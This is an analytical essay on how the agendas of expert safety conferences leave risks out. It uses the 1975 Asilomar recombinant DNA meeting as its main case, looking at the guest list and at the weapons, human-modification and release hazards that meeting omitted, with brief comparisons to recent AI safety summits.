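# Who sets the agenda of expert safety conferences, and which risks drop out

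## How a conference agenda can leave a risk out

At an expert safety conference, scientists, government officials or both try to settle which dangers of a new technology need attention and what to do about them. The usual model is the February 1975 meeting of molecular biologists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They discussed recombinant DNA, which scientists make in a laboratory by joining genetic material from different sources.

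"Asilomar" has since become a common noun. In *On Asilomars*, Hank Greely of Stanford Law School uses it for a process in which scientists call for a pause in their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. He counted a 2010 meeting of nearly 200 experts on climate engineering as a second example, but thought a couple of cases were too few to tell whether the process works. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) is harsher, arguing that the 1975 meeting left behind a habit of scientific self-regulation more than any particular rule, and that this habit won public acquiescence in the short run but led to distrust later.

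These meetings rarely have any legal power, but their conclusions can become binding rules. The organisers of the 1975 conference, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), recommended in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that laboratories match their containment (the physical and biological barriers that keep engineered organisms inside) to the estimated risk of each experiment. Sixteen months later the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that gave each type of experiment a containment level (Talbot, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*). The guidelines applied from that day to the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH 1976), which made the conference's recommendation a condition of funding.

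Other meetings aim to set research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts the open problems of AI safety under headings that a funder could use to choose projects, and one of the headings is "loss-of-control risk assessment". Some meetings mainly produce an accepted list of dangers. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, the UK government's chair's statement recorded that participants found three dangers "particularly pressing": misuse (people deliberately using AI for attacks, fraud or weapons), loss of control (AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot correct), and sudden leaps in capability.

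The meetings fall into three families:

- **Recombinant DNA:** scientists raise the alarm at a research conference (1973); a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences calls for a partial pause (July 1974); Asilomar (February 1975); NIH guidelines (June 1976).
- **Germline editing**, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change: a call for a moratorium (March 2015); international summits in Washington (December 2015), Hong Kong (November 2018) and London (March 2023).
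- **AI:** researchers' meetings at Asilomar (2009), in Puerto Rico (2015) and at Asilomar again (2017); government summits at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), with Geneva due in June 2027.

### Agenda power and non-decisions

Political scientists developed the theory of how an agenda leaves things out with town politics in mind. E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that every organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, because its rules and habits determine what counts as its business. He called this the "mobilization of bias".

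The idea became sharper in a debate about power in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied who got their way on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found different winners in each. Bachrach and Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that counting wins and vetoes misses part of how power works, because a group may also hold power by keeping proposals from coming up at all. They gave the example of a New Haven citizens' commission that never blocked anything the mayor sent it. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was weak. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that it might equally have been so strong that the mayor sent it only proposals it would accept.

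A conference committee can narrow a meeting in good faith, without anyone plotting to keep a risk out. Bachrach and Baratz thought that the people who dominate a town may not notice that they do if nobody has ever seriously challenged them, and the same goes for a committee.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined a non-decision situation as one in which dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. The paper distinguishes this from deciding not to act. For example, the 1976 NIH guidelines recorded a decision not to act when they told researchers not to begin experiments that would release engineered organisms into the environment. Anyone who disliked that decision could dispute the text of the guidelines, whereas a non-decision leaves no text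 to dispute.

An everyday example comes from a study of Springdale, a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators there had real complaints. But the town settled everything by unanimous vote, rural values prevailed, and few of the leaders were professionals, so the administrators kept their complaints to themselves and the town never voted on them.

One obvious objection is that a non-decision is not an event, so anybody can be accused of one. Bachrach and Baratz agreed that nobody can see the non-decision itself, but wrote that an observer can see the latent issue and the rules and values that hold it back. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, thinks the debate was mostly about method, and notes that Dahl had discussed agenda control in print as early as 1953. That seems right, since hardly anyone denies that agendas exert power, but it is hard to show in a given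 case. A critic who thinks a conference kept a risk off its agenda has to show first that there was a risk to leave out.

### Framing and undone science

Framing can also make an issue disappear, even when everyone is free to speak. Framing means describing a problem in a way that makes some causes, harms and remedies relevant and others not. A long dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes, one of the cases in *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), shows how much framing can matter.

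Chemical companies and federal regulators asked whether each chlorinated substance was safe, and left it to the public to prove harm. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an advisory body of the United States and Canada, wanted to treat the whole class as dangerous until companies showed otherwise. Under the regulators' approach, nobody would ask about chlorine chemistry as a whole. Critics also counted tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of chlorinated products, by-products and breakdown products, far too many to test one at a time.

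Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for areas of research that social movements or civil society groups think worth studying but that stay unfunded, incomplete or ignored. In the chlorine case, this includes a range of non-chlorine chemicals and processes that industry might have developed by now if a century of research money had not gone to chlorine instead. They propose that because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of public and private funders, scientists tend to study what fits those elites' assumptions and interests.

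Frickel and colleagues add that the pattern is only a tendency, because elites disagree with each other, funders differ, and some research is cheap enough to do without a grant. Their evidence is four studies, three of them on environmental science and health, and they leave open whether the pattern holds in other fields. The concept also relies on campaigners to identify what is missing, and they can be wrong about what deserves study. Still, the concept suggests a loop in how conferences treat hazards. A hazard that nobody has studied looks speculative, so organisers are reluctant to give it a session, and without a session nobody calls for the studies.

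### Five points at which a risk can fall away

A conference can leave out a risk at five points: the convener's mandate, the guest list, the stated question, the timetable, and the drafting of the published statement.

The convener is the person or body that calls the meeting, pays for it or chooses its organising committee, and the mandate is what the convener wants from it. The Geneva summit on AI is a current example. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for some forty countries, named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats to recognise, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Five weeks later the Swiss government set the summit's motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists these as the use of AI for innovation, well-being and social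 progress, and its reliable and responsible development and use. The second priority could cover all the threats Rösti named, but it doesn't guarantee that the summit will address any of them.

Conference participants raise the hazards they know about. Berg and colleagues acknowledged in 1975 that the molecular biologists who build recombinant DNA do not generally study how bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and would need help from people who do. The standard remedy, which the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* also gives, is to widen participation and give the new participants the knowledge they need. But this may not be enough, since the Springdale administrators kept quiet precisely because they lived in the town and knew its rules.

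A conference's stated question openly limits which risks participants discuss. If a convener asks how research can go ahead safely, participants will list hazards that a safety procedure can reduce. Concerns about whether the research should go ahead at all, or who will profit from it, fit that question poorly, so a chair can rule them out of order without ill will.

The timetable can sideline a hazard in a way that is harder to see, because the hazard still appears on the programme. It may get twenty minutes on the last afternoon, after half the participants have left for the airport, or its session may come when the organisers have already begun to write their conclusions. Organisers also tend to give time to subjects on which somebody has data to present, so hazards that remain unstudied, a case of undone science, tend to get less.

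Then a few people write the statement, and most later readers will know the meeting only through it. Drafters can cut a hazard or just rank it lower. The Bletchley chair's statement lists three pressing dangers and then records a substantive discussion of AI's wider effects on society, which kept that subject in the record but put it second. Like the New Haven mayor, drafters who need many signatures have an incentive to leave out a sentence that would start a fight, and the omission leaves no record that anyone rejected it.

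### When to call a risk "dropped"

Any conference of three or four days leaves out nearly everything. If an omission is to count as a finding, "dropped" needs a stricter meaning than "absent". A hazard counts as dropped when it meets four conditions:

1. People knew of it at the time.
2. Someone could have raised it, either a participant or a person whom the organisers could reasonably have invited.
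3. The agenda lacked it.
4. Later decisions relied on the gap, treating the hazard as absent or as settled.

The first condition is often the easiest to check. Critics objected within hours of the British government publishing the scope of the Bletchley summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes one of them, the social scientist Jack Stilgoe, who listed misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and risks to creators as other possible priorities. These risks were therefore known before the summit took place.

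It can be unclear whether a case meets the third condition. Berg and colleagues warned in a single sentence of serious problems from the large-scale use of recombinant DNA in industry, medicine and agriculture. They asked for more research before anyone attempted it, but did not set out a plan for dealing with those problems.

Most accusations will fail on the fourth condition, which requires the critic to identify a rule, budget or later report that would have been different if the hazard had been on the agenda. Without one, the critic has shown only an omission that may have made no difference.

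Hindsight makes this harder, because old warnings about a harm seem more prominent after it has happened than they did at the time. Frickel and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Matthias Gross, distinguish three kinds of gap in knowledge: those that people recognise and want to fill, those that they recognise and consider dangerous or not worth filling, and those that nobody has noticed. It makes no sense to blame a convener for a gap that nobody had noticed, and Berg and colleagues said that they could not foresee every future experiment. The evidence for the first two conditions therefore has to come from letters, articles, programmes or minutes that date from before the meeting or from the meeting itself.

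People often look back for omitted hazards that later hurt someone, but seldom for the many omitted worries that came to nothing. Because of this selection effect, a collection of dropped risks will make organisers look more careless than they were. Hindsight can also mislead us about the hazards that did get onto an agenda. Talbot, looking back years after Asilomar, still described the risks of recombinant DNA research as hypothetical, but that does not show that the biologists were wrong to spend four days on them. The cleanest way to avoid hindsight bias is to list the known hazards in advance, and there is still time to do that for Geneva.

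Even a hazard that meets the first three conditions may be missing for a good reason. In its introduction to the Bletchley summit, the UK government said it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that existing international processes were the best place to address them. It cited work by bodies including the OECD and the Council of Europe. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* reports the same reasoning from British officials, who wanted a specific conversation, which other forums were not having, about the most advanced models. This argument is reasonable, because a two-day meeting that takes on every harm from AI will probably settle nothing about any of them.

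A convener's claim that a risk is "best addressed elsewhere" can be checked. Another body must exist, have taken up the hazard, and have some means of acting on it. If so, the convener has divided the labour without dropping the risk. Otherwise, leaving it off the agenda amounts to a non-decision.

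## Who was invited to the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, chose most of the people who came to Asilomar in 1975. He came to this role over four years, through a phone call, a vote on the last morning of another conference and a colleague's recommendation. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account and lists the participants. Fredrickson was an interested party, since he ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981 and set up its guidelines, but anyone can check his list name by name.

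### How the choice came to Berg

On 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, a young microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object to an experiment that Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz had described to Pollack's summer course. The Stanford group planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted other scientists, found some of them uneasy, and postponed that part of the work. Mertz also had doubts, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. At MIT she had taken a class that covered the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation, and after Pollack's objection she told Berg she would not continue with the project.

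Berg asked Pollack to help him organise a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses. It was held at Asilomar in January 1973. Pollack and two colleagues proposed names, and Berg decided the final list. About 100 biomedical scientists came, nearly all of them American, and the organisers made no effort to invite the press. The published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA.

Serious discussion of the subject began that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, reported that he could join two plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Later that day, Ed Ziff and Paul Sedat, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs for time to discuss the dangers. The chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, scheduled the discussion for the start of the final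 morning. Within about half an hour, the attendees who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee, and Singer and Söll wrote the letter.

The voters had no say in who sat on that committee. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, passed the letter to a new division for the life sciences. The division's executive committee asked Singer who might take charge, she suggested Berg, and Handler asked him. Berg picked six others for a one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974. He had noticed one of them, Richard Roblin, because Roblin wrote to the Academy to ask what had happened to the Gordon letter.

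Stanley Cohen, a Stanford colleague who had built recombinant plasmids with Boyer, reportedly asked to join too. According to the journalist John Lear, whose account Fredrickson repeats, Berg refused, saying that the committee would consist of cancer researchers. Cohen turned up at MIT a day after the meeting and learned that no plasmid experts had attended. He worried that the committee would restrict his field in particular, and threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter, and later added Boyer and two more Stanford scientists, bringing the number of signatories from seven to eleven. Cohen got in because a rival letter from a scientist in his position would have been embarrassing, and a laboratory technician would not have had that leverage.

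Berg's eleven-member committee published its letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would make new plasmids able to spread antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. It also called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" early the next year. Fredrickson rightly defends the final guest list as faithful to that phrase, but the committee's wording had already excluded most outsiders seven months before the Asilomar meeting.

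In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues later wrote that they had invited people whom the session chairs picked, people who did or planned to do recombinant DNA research, and experts with special insight into the hazards. They also wrote that they kept numbers down so that discussion would be frank, and did not seek official representatives of any agency. The third criterion would have let in an epidemiologist or a soil ecologist, but it is still unclear how Berg applied it. Cobb (2025) writes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the selection "remains unstudied" and seems to have been largely Berg's personal choice.

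Berg had help choosing whom to invite from Western Europe. By November 1974 he had drawn up a list of candidates and asked the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, how many of them it could pay for. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that EMBO also appointed a delegation of five, and that Sydney Brenner, the Cambridge biologist on the organising committee, suggested further names. More than half of the 35 Europeans who came belonged to EMBO. A second body had therefore vetted part of the list, but its members were molecular biologists.

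Berg did not always insist on technical expertise. The immunologist Niels Jerne hesitated to join the organising committee because he felt he knew too little about the field. Berg replied that the committee did not require first-hand knowledge of the technology but needed "wisdom, good judgment and an appreciation of the issues", as Cobb quotes him. The same argument would have justified inviting a public-health officer. Jerne accepted but took no part in the preparations, and he missed the conference, by his own account because he had a fever.

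### How many came

The published counts differ, though by less than they seem to. *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (Dworkin, 1978) is a firsthand account by one of the lawyers who attended.

| Source | Americans | From abroad | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, 1975 report | 83 | 51 | 21 |
| Dworkin | 82 scientists and 4 lawyers, plus organisers and Academy staff | 52 scientists | 16 |
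| Fredrickson, main text | about 90 | 60 | 16 |
| Fredrickson, list of names | 90, including 4 organisers and 4 lawyers | 54, including 1 organiser | 16 |

Dworkin's 82 scientists and four lawyers add up to 86, the number of Americans on Fredrickson's list who were not organisers. Adding the four American organisers gives 90, the figure in Fredrickson's text. Dworkin's count of foreigners differs from the list's by one if Brenner is excluded. Fredrickson's figure of 60 foreigners may include people who accepted but did not attend, because he was counting invitees. His text also puts them in 12 countries, but his list has 15, which looks like a slip. The organisers' own total of 134, leaving out the press, is ten lower than the list's and harder to explain.

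Sources also disagree on the number of lawyers. Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalled 15 years after the conference that he was one of five non-scientists invited, all lawyers. Fredrickson lists four. Either a fifth declined or Green misremembered. If there were four, scientists outnumbered lawyers by about 35 to one, the same ratio Dworkin gives.

### Who was on the list

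Fredrickson lists 144 attendees, not counting the press. All eleven signatories of the July 1974 letter came. Of the people who had raised the alarm over Mertz's experiment or at the Gordon Conference, only Singer came. Pollack, Mertz, Ziff, Sedat and Söll are not on the list. It does not show whether any of them were invited and declined, and Mertz moved to England after her doctorate. But the list does include John Morrow, who had been a student in the same laboratory as Mertz and whose experiment put animal DNA into bacteria.

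Job titles are a rough guide to the guests' fields. At least 15 of the 90 Americans held posts in microbiology or bacteriology, but those departments also employed molecular biologists such as Boyer and David Baltimore, so that count overstates how many were experts on germs. Three men ran safety or environmental-control offices at the NIH. At least five guests, American and foreign, came from agricultural or veterinary institutions. None of the listed posts was in epidemiology, occupational health or the ecology of wild organisms.

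Eleven of the Americans worked at the NIH and two at the National Science Foundation, and those two agencies paid for the meeting. Stanford sent eight people, more than any other university. Only six of the 144 worked for companies or company institutes, including Merck, General Electric and Roche. Commercial interest at the meeting extended beyond those six, because Stanford had applied in November 1974 for a patent on the techniques that Cohen and Boyer had developed, and both men were guests.

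The largest group from abroad was from Britain, with 11 people including Brenner. France and Switzerland had six each, and West Germany and the Soviet Union had five each. The rest worked in Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, Poland, Italy and smaller Western European countries, except for one EMBO official. Judging by first names, six participants were women. One was Singer, three were officials at the National Science Foundation or the Academy, and two worked in research laboratories. The share of women was higher among the press, at five of 16.

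The four lawyers were unrepresentative of the public. Daniel Singer, who picked the panel of lawyers, was married to Maxine Singer and was vice president of the Hastings Institute, a bioethics centre. Green was a trustee of the same institute. On the first evening, a young biologist learned that Green taught law and asked him what he was doing there.

Berg invited people with a wide range of opinions, including some who disagreed with him, but their professions varied very little. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, had complained in *Nature* that the 1974 letter was pompous. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama had circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter limits. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had for years refused to share certain hybrid viruses unless the recipients promised to take precautions. Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, later told Michigan Public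 (2025) that although the dangers were the reason for the meeting, the participants were excited mainly by the prospect of doing the research.

### Who was missing, and why

Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who attended, thought the meeting lacked "ecologists with a global point of view". The programme did cover the ecology of plasmids and gut bacteria, so the organisers had considered that engineered bacteria might live inside people, but they relied on bacteriologists for this subject. Kourilsky's complaint applies better to what such bacteria might do in soil, water or farm animals. The few agricultural scientists could say something about this, but they were not a substitute for ecologists.

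People on both sides of the argument admitted the shortage of public-health expertise. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes an interview in which Norton Zinder, who had sat on Berg's 1974 committee, said that most early researchers in the field had "very little microbiological training". Anderson, who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection for Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" and was still saying in 1990 that too few of them had handled pathogens.

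Missing expertise can make people overrate one hazard while they overlook another. Anderson came with evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and in 1977 another conference, at Falmouth, dismissed the idea that the strain could easily become a dangerous pathogen. If more outsiders like Anderson had attended in 1975, the participants might well have worried less about epidemics, although critics of the guest list usually assume that more outsiders would have meant more hazards on the agenda.

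Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976) complained that the organisers had invited almost nobody but research directors. The group, a network of politically radical scientists, said the conference had left out fields such as epidemiology, occupational health and microbial ecology, as well as the laboratory workers who do the experiments and face the greatest risk. The complaint about workers seems right, since nobody on the list is described as a technician or union official. The complaint about missing safety expertise is overstated, since the list includes three NIH safety officials, although they were managers and may not have seen the risk as a technician did.

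Nobody on the list worked in Africa, Latin America, China or India. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy points out that these places later saw the problems of biotechnology differently. Civil society groups brought in local farmers, and some governments contested patents on genetically modified crops. Most of this happened after the conference, so it shows more about what a broader group of invitees might eventually have raised than about what anyone was ready to raise in February 1975.

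The absence of Matthew Meselson of Harvard is more puzzling. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of protein that cuts DNA at chosen points, and had campaigned against biological weapons, a subject the organisers kept off the agenda. Cobb found nothing about an invitation in Meselson's papers and apparently nothing in Berg's. Other absent scientists may not have cared, since most molecular biologists took no part in the debate.

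None of this evidence suggests that ecologists, technicians or scientists from poorer countries declined invitations. But two histories agree that Berg invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist and member of Science for the People, who did not come. It is unclear whether Berg also invited Jonathan King of MIT. Only one well-documented invitation therefore supports Dworkin's statement that the organisers invited their opponents, who then boycotted the meeting.

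Nine members of the group sent a letter instead of attending. In *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues told the participants that they did not believe molecular biologists could regulate this work wisely on their own. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a real part in the decision. Somebody handed out copies on the third morning, but the participants never formally discussed the letter. Brenner, who regretted the critics' absence, said afterwards that most people had read it and thrown it away.

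Dworkin thought it was rational for the critics to stay away. He reasoned that they were too few to block a statement or win one against the research. Their only other choices, joining a compromise or dissenting from whatever passed, would have lent the result their moral authority. King, whom Cobb quotes, said that a lone left-winger among 150 participants would have been "a set-up".

Dworkin's argument depends on his claim that the critics opposed all recombinant DNA research, but that claim seems too strong. A year later, Science for the People wrote that it would be prudent to go ahead with the less dangerous experiments. People who thought that might have valued a compromise. But their main demand was public participation, and a seat for Beckwith would not have met it. The signatories were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists, so the conference would have had no more ecologists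 if all nine had attended.

The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose suggestions Fredrickson summarises, thought the organisers could also have found guests by asking health organisations for nominations, putting out an open call for papers, and approaching environmental and occupational-health groups. Krimsky conceded that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues. They had a reasonable case for limiting the meeting to people who could follow the technical talks, because they had three and a half days, a worldwide pause in force and no precedent, but a few specialists in neighbouring fields could have followed the talks too.

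### What a few more invitations would have changed

A hypothetical calculation helps show how much a few outsiders can do. The only real number in it is the size of the conference, which was 140 people by Fredrickson's list, not counting the lawyers and the press.

Suppose that all 140 participants are molecular biologists and that each independently has a 1% chance of raising some ecological hazard. The chance that nobody raises it is 0.99^140, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 76%. On average, only 1.4 people would raise it. Now suppose that the meeting adopts a hazard only if 10% of participants, or 14 people, support it, and that only those who would raise it count as supporters. The chance of reaching 14 is less than one in a billion.

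Then let the organisers invite ten ecologists, each with a 30% chance of raising the hazard. They add three expected supporters.

| Room | Chance that somebody raises the hazard | Expected supporters | Supporters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 biologists | about 75% | 1.4 | 14 |
| 140 biologists and 10 ecologists | about 99% | 4.4 | 15 |
| 140 biologists and 63 ecologists | almost certain | 20.3 | 21 |

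The ten ecologists almost guarantee that somebody mentions the hazard, but it remains far short of adoption. To raise expected support to 10% of the room, the organisers would need 63 ecologists if they added seats, or 44 if they kept the room at 140 and replaced biologists. Under a rule like this one, a few specialists can get a hazard discussed but hardly affect what the meeting adopts.

Asilomar had no 10% rule, and real participants do not decide independently. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, which would make the 75% too high. Participants also persuade each other, which would make the expected support too low. For example, a single phone call from Pollack, along with the doubts of the people Berg then consulted, led Berg to change his plans.

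Persuasion also seems to have worked in one of the conference's small working groups. Fredrickson writes that Andrew Lewis refused to sign the report of the panel on animal viruses because he wanted experiments to wait for safer carriers of the foreign DNA. A day later the panel issued a unanimous report that moved towards his position. Lewis was one of seven people on the panel, but one of 140 at the conference. An organiser with only a few places for outsiders would probably do better to put them on the panels that write the first drafts than to spread them across the whole conference.

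## Why the 1975 conference left other hazards out

The guests at Asilomar brought many worries about recombinant DNA, but the organisers gave them a narrow question. David Baltimore of MIT had the first twenty minutes of Monday morning to explain the meeting's history, aim and task, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Program International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). He told the participants they were there to decide which experiments scientists should or should not do, and what scientists should do before starting one. As Fredrickson paraphrases the speech, Baltimore put the hazards ahead of the benefits and molecular biology. He warned that if the participants failed to agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

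In their summary statement, Berg and colleagues similarly asked whether the 1974 pause should end and, if so, how the work could go ahead with minimal risk to laboratory workers, the public and the animals and plants "sharing our ecosystems". To answer this, the participants had to consider what could go wrong in each type of experiment. In most types, the main danger was that an altered bacterium or virus would escape from the laboratory.

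### Matching barriers to experiments

Barriers matched to an estimated risk are only as reliable as the estimate. Berg and colleagues admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", but they sorted the main types of experiment into four levels of containment and asked scientists to postpone a few experiments.

| Level | Example | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
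| Low | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, access for laboratory staff only |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly elsewhere |
| High | The riskier experiments with genes that make bacteria more dangerous | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
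| Deferred | Genes from highly dangerous germs, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of culture making a harmful product | None judged good enough |

Berg and colleagues relied most on the weakened bacteria, which they thought could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Some participants thought the whole exercise excessive. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that one researcher said he had swallowed his engineered microbe and felt fine, and that James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

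A scale of barriers suits organisms that everybody wants to contain. It doesn't cover the deliberate release of an organism, whether to kill people or to protect a crop. Nor does it cover harms that involve no escape, such as a doctor altering a child's genes or a university profiting from a technique while its staff help write the safety rules for it. The conference left these hazards out entirely or almost entirely, for different reasons.

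### Biological weapons

The organisers knew about the risk of biological warfare and set it aside. In a letter of 22 May to Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Baltimore (1975) wrote that the potential to create new agents of biological warfare was inherent in the technology. He said the conference had not discussed it because the organisers were more concerned about what current research might do to public health.

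The conference's documents support his account. Weapons do not appear in the draft that participants debated on the last morning, in the statement that the National Academy of Sciences approved on 20 May, or in the version that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in *Science* on 6 June 1975 as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The only military-sounding word is "disarmed", which the organisers used for the weakened bacteria. A weapons designer might want to try some of the deferred experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, but Berg and colleagues deferred them because no existing laboratory could contain the results.

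The usual defence for leaving out biological weapons is that diplomats had already dealt with the problem. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, had been open for signature since 1972 and came into force a month after the conference. Cobb also gives this as the apparent reason nobody discussed weapons. But Baltimore wrote to Iklé that the organisers had become concerned about the treaty's coverage "now that the Asilomar Conference is behind us". He thought Article I, which bans biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", seemed to cover recombinant DNA, and he asked whether the US government agreed and whether other countries might read it differently.

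The lawyers' question turned out to be easy to answer. Meselson (1976), a Harvard biologist who was not on the guest list, told a Senate aide that the Convention "certainly" prohibited such uses, though he still wanted an explicit official statement. By September 1976 the United States had submitted a statement on recombinant DNA to the disarmament conference in Geneva.

Compliance was the harder problem, because the Soviet Union had signed the Convention but had recently started a large secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the "affable" Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it, but he does not say which of the five Soviet guests he means or what they did. The programme was dangerous. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a secret Soviet weapons facility and killed 66 people, according to the Hoover Institution. But anthrax is a natural disease, so the accident is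 not evidence that anyone had used recombinant DNA to make a weapon.

A session on weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, since the delegates who knew about it had strong reasons to keep quiet. Such a session might have made the other participants more suspicious of a treaty that had no system of inspections. But an argument between Americans and Soviets over weapons could easily have used up a day of the three-and-a-half-day conference.

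### Altering people

Molecular biologists had worried about human genetic engineering for years before they worried about escaped bacteria. In 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about what manipulating human genes might lead to. Yi writes that the debate interested the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, who taught the class on gene manipulation that Janet Mertz took. In a paper that grew out of the class, Signer asked who would decide "how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied".

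The organisers were familiar with these arguments. Berg had discussed the social consequences of the new biology with Leon Kass, later a well-known bioethicist, over dinner at Maxine Singer's house in 1970, and they later exchanged letters about it. Richard Roblin, another organiser, had co-written an article in *Science* on the possibility of gene therapy. According to Yi, Berg invited Roblin to the January 1973 meeting at Asilomar partly because of that article, so the subject had a place at the first Asilomar meeting but not at the second.

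The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch, counted "human genetic intervention" among the ethical issues that the 1975 conference excluded. Berg and colleagues listed "ethical and legal concerns" as one of the conference's five subject areas, but they gave the session to lawyers, and their summary statement contains nothing about changing people's genes. It singles out primate DNA for special care only because that DNA might carry hidden viruses.

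The organisers had a fair excuse for leaving out the genetic modification of humans. In 1975 scientists could put foreign genes into bacteria, and Mertz remembered thinking that this was "still a long way from being able to change people's genes". People also disagree about whether changing human genes is right, and safety equipment could not have settled that. A vote on it would probably have split the conference without affecting anybody's work the following week.

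Forty years after the conference, heritable genetic changes became an urgent question, and Baltimore and Berg were among the biologists who asked for a worldwide moratorium on them.

### Deliberate release

*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives the most detailed criticism of the conference on this point. It reports a complaint from ecologists and farmers that the conference "did not even consider" the deliberate release of modified organisms, because the scientists felt unable to assess or manage the risks. It adds that participants never discussed the difference between laboratory and industrial-scale work.

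Their point about industrial scale is wrong. The organisers' draft, the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, asked scientists to defer "any large scale industrial, commercial, agricultural or other applications" until national scientific bodies had issued guidelines. The clause ended a sentence about bacteria with genes for disease or antibiotic resistance, so the organisers may have meant it to cover only those bacteria. The final statement omits the clause, but Berg and colleagues kept their one-sentence warning about large-scale use and set the ten-litre limit for harmful products. They also wrote that before anyone attempted large-scale use, it would be "particularly important" to know whether engineered microbes, or the DNA itself, could infect higher organisms.

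The complaint about release is more accurate. Large-scale use doesn't always involve release, because a drug factory can keep thousands of litres of bacteria in sealed tanks, but a farmer who sprays bacteria on a field intends them to spread. Agricultural applications would often involve release, so the hazard was implied, but the organisers never asked how to judge whether a release was safe.

The first official rules, the NIH guidelines of 1976, were stricter than the conference had been, since they barred researchers from releasing engineered organisms at all. But they were little help when people wanted to begin such work. As late as December 1986 they had no specific containment conditions for research on whole plants and animals, and the Department of Agriculture had to bring together scientists from universities, government and industry to discuss and redraft them (Federal Register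 1994). Meanwhile the Reagan administration had decided to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and not to regulate the process itself. According to Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, officials approved agricultural releases with little public notice, and activists had to sue to obtain the environmental impact statements that the law already required.

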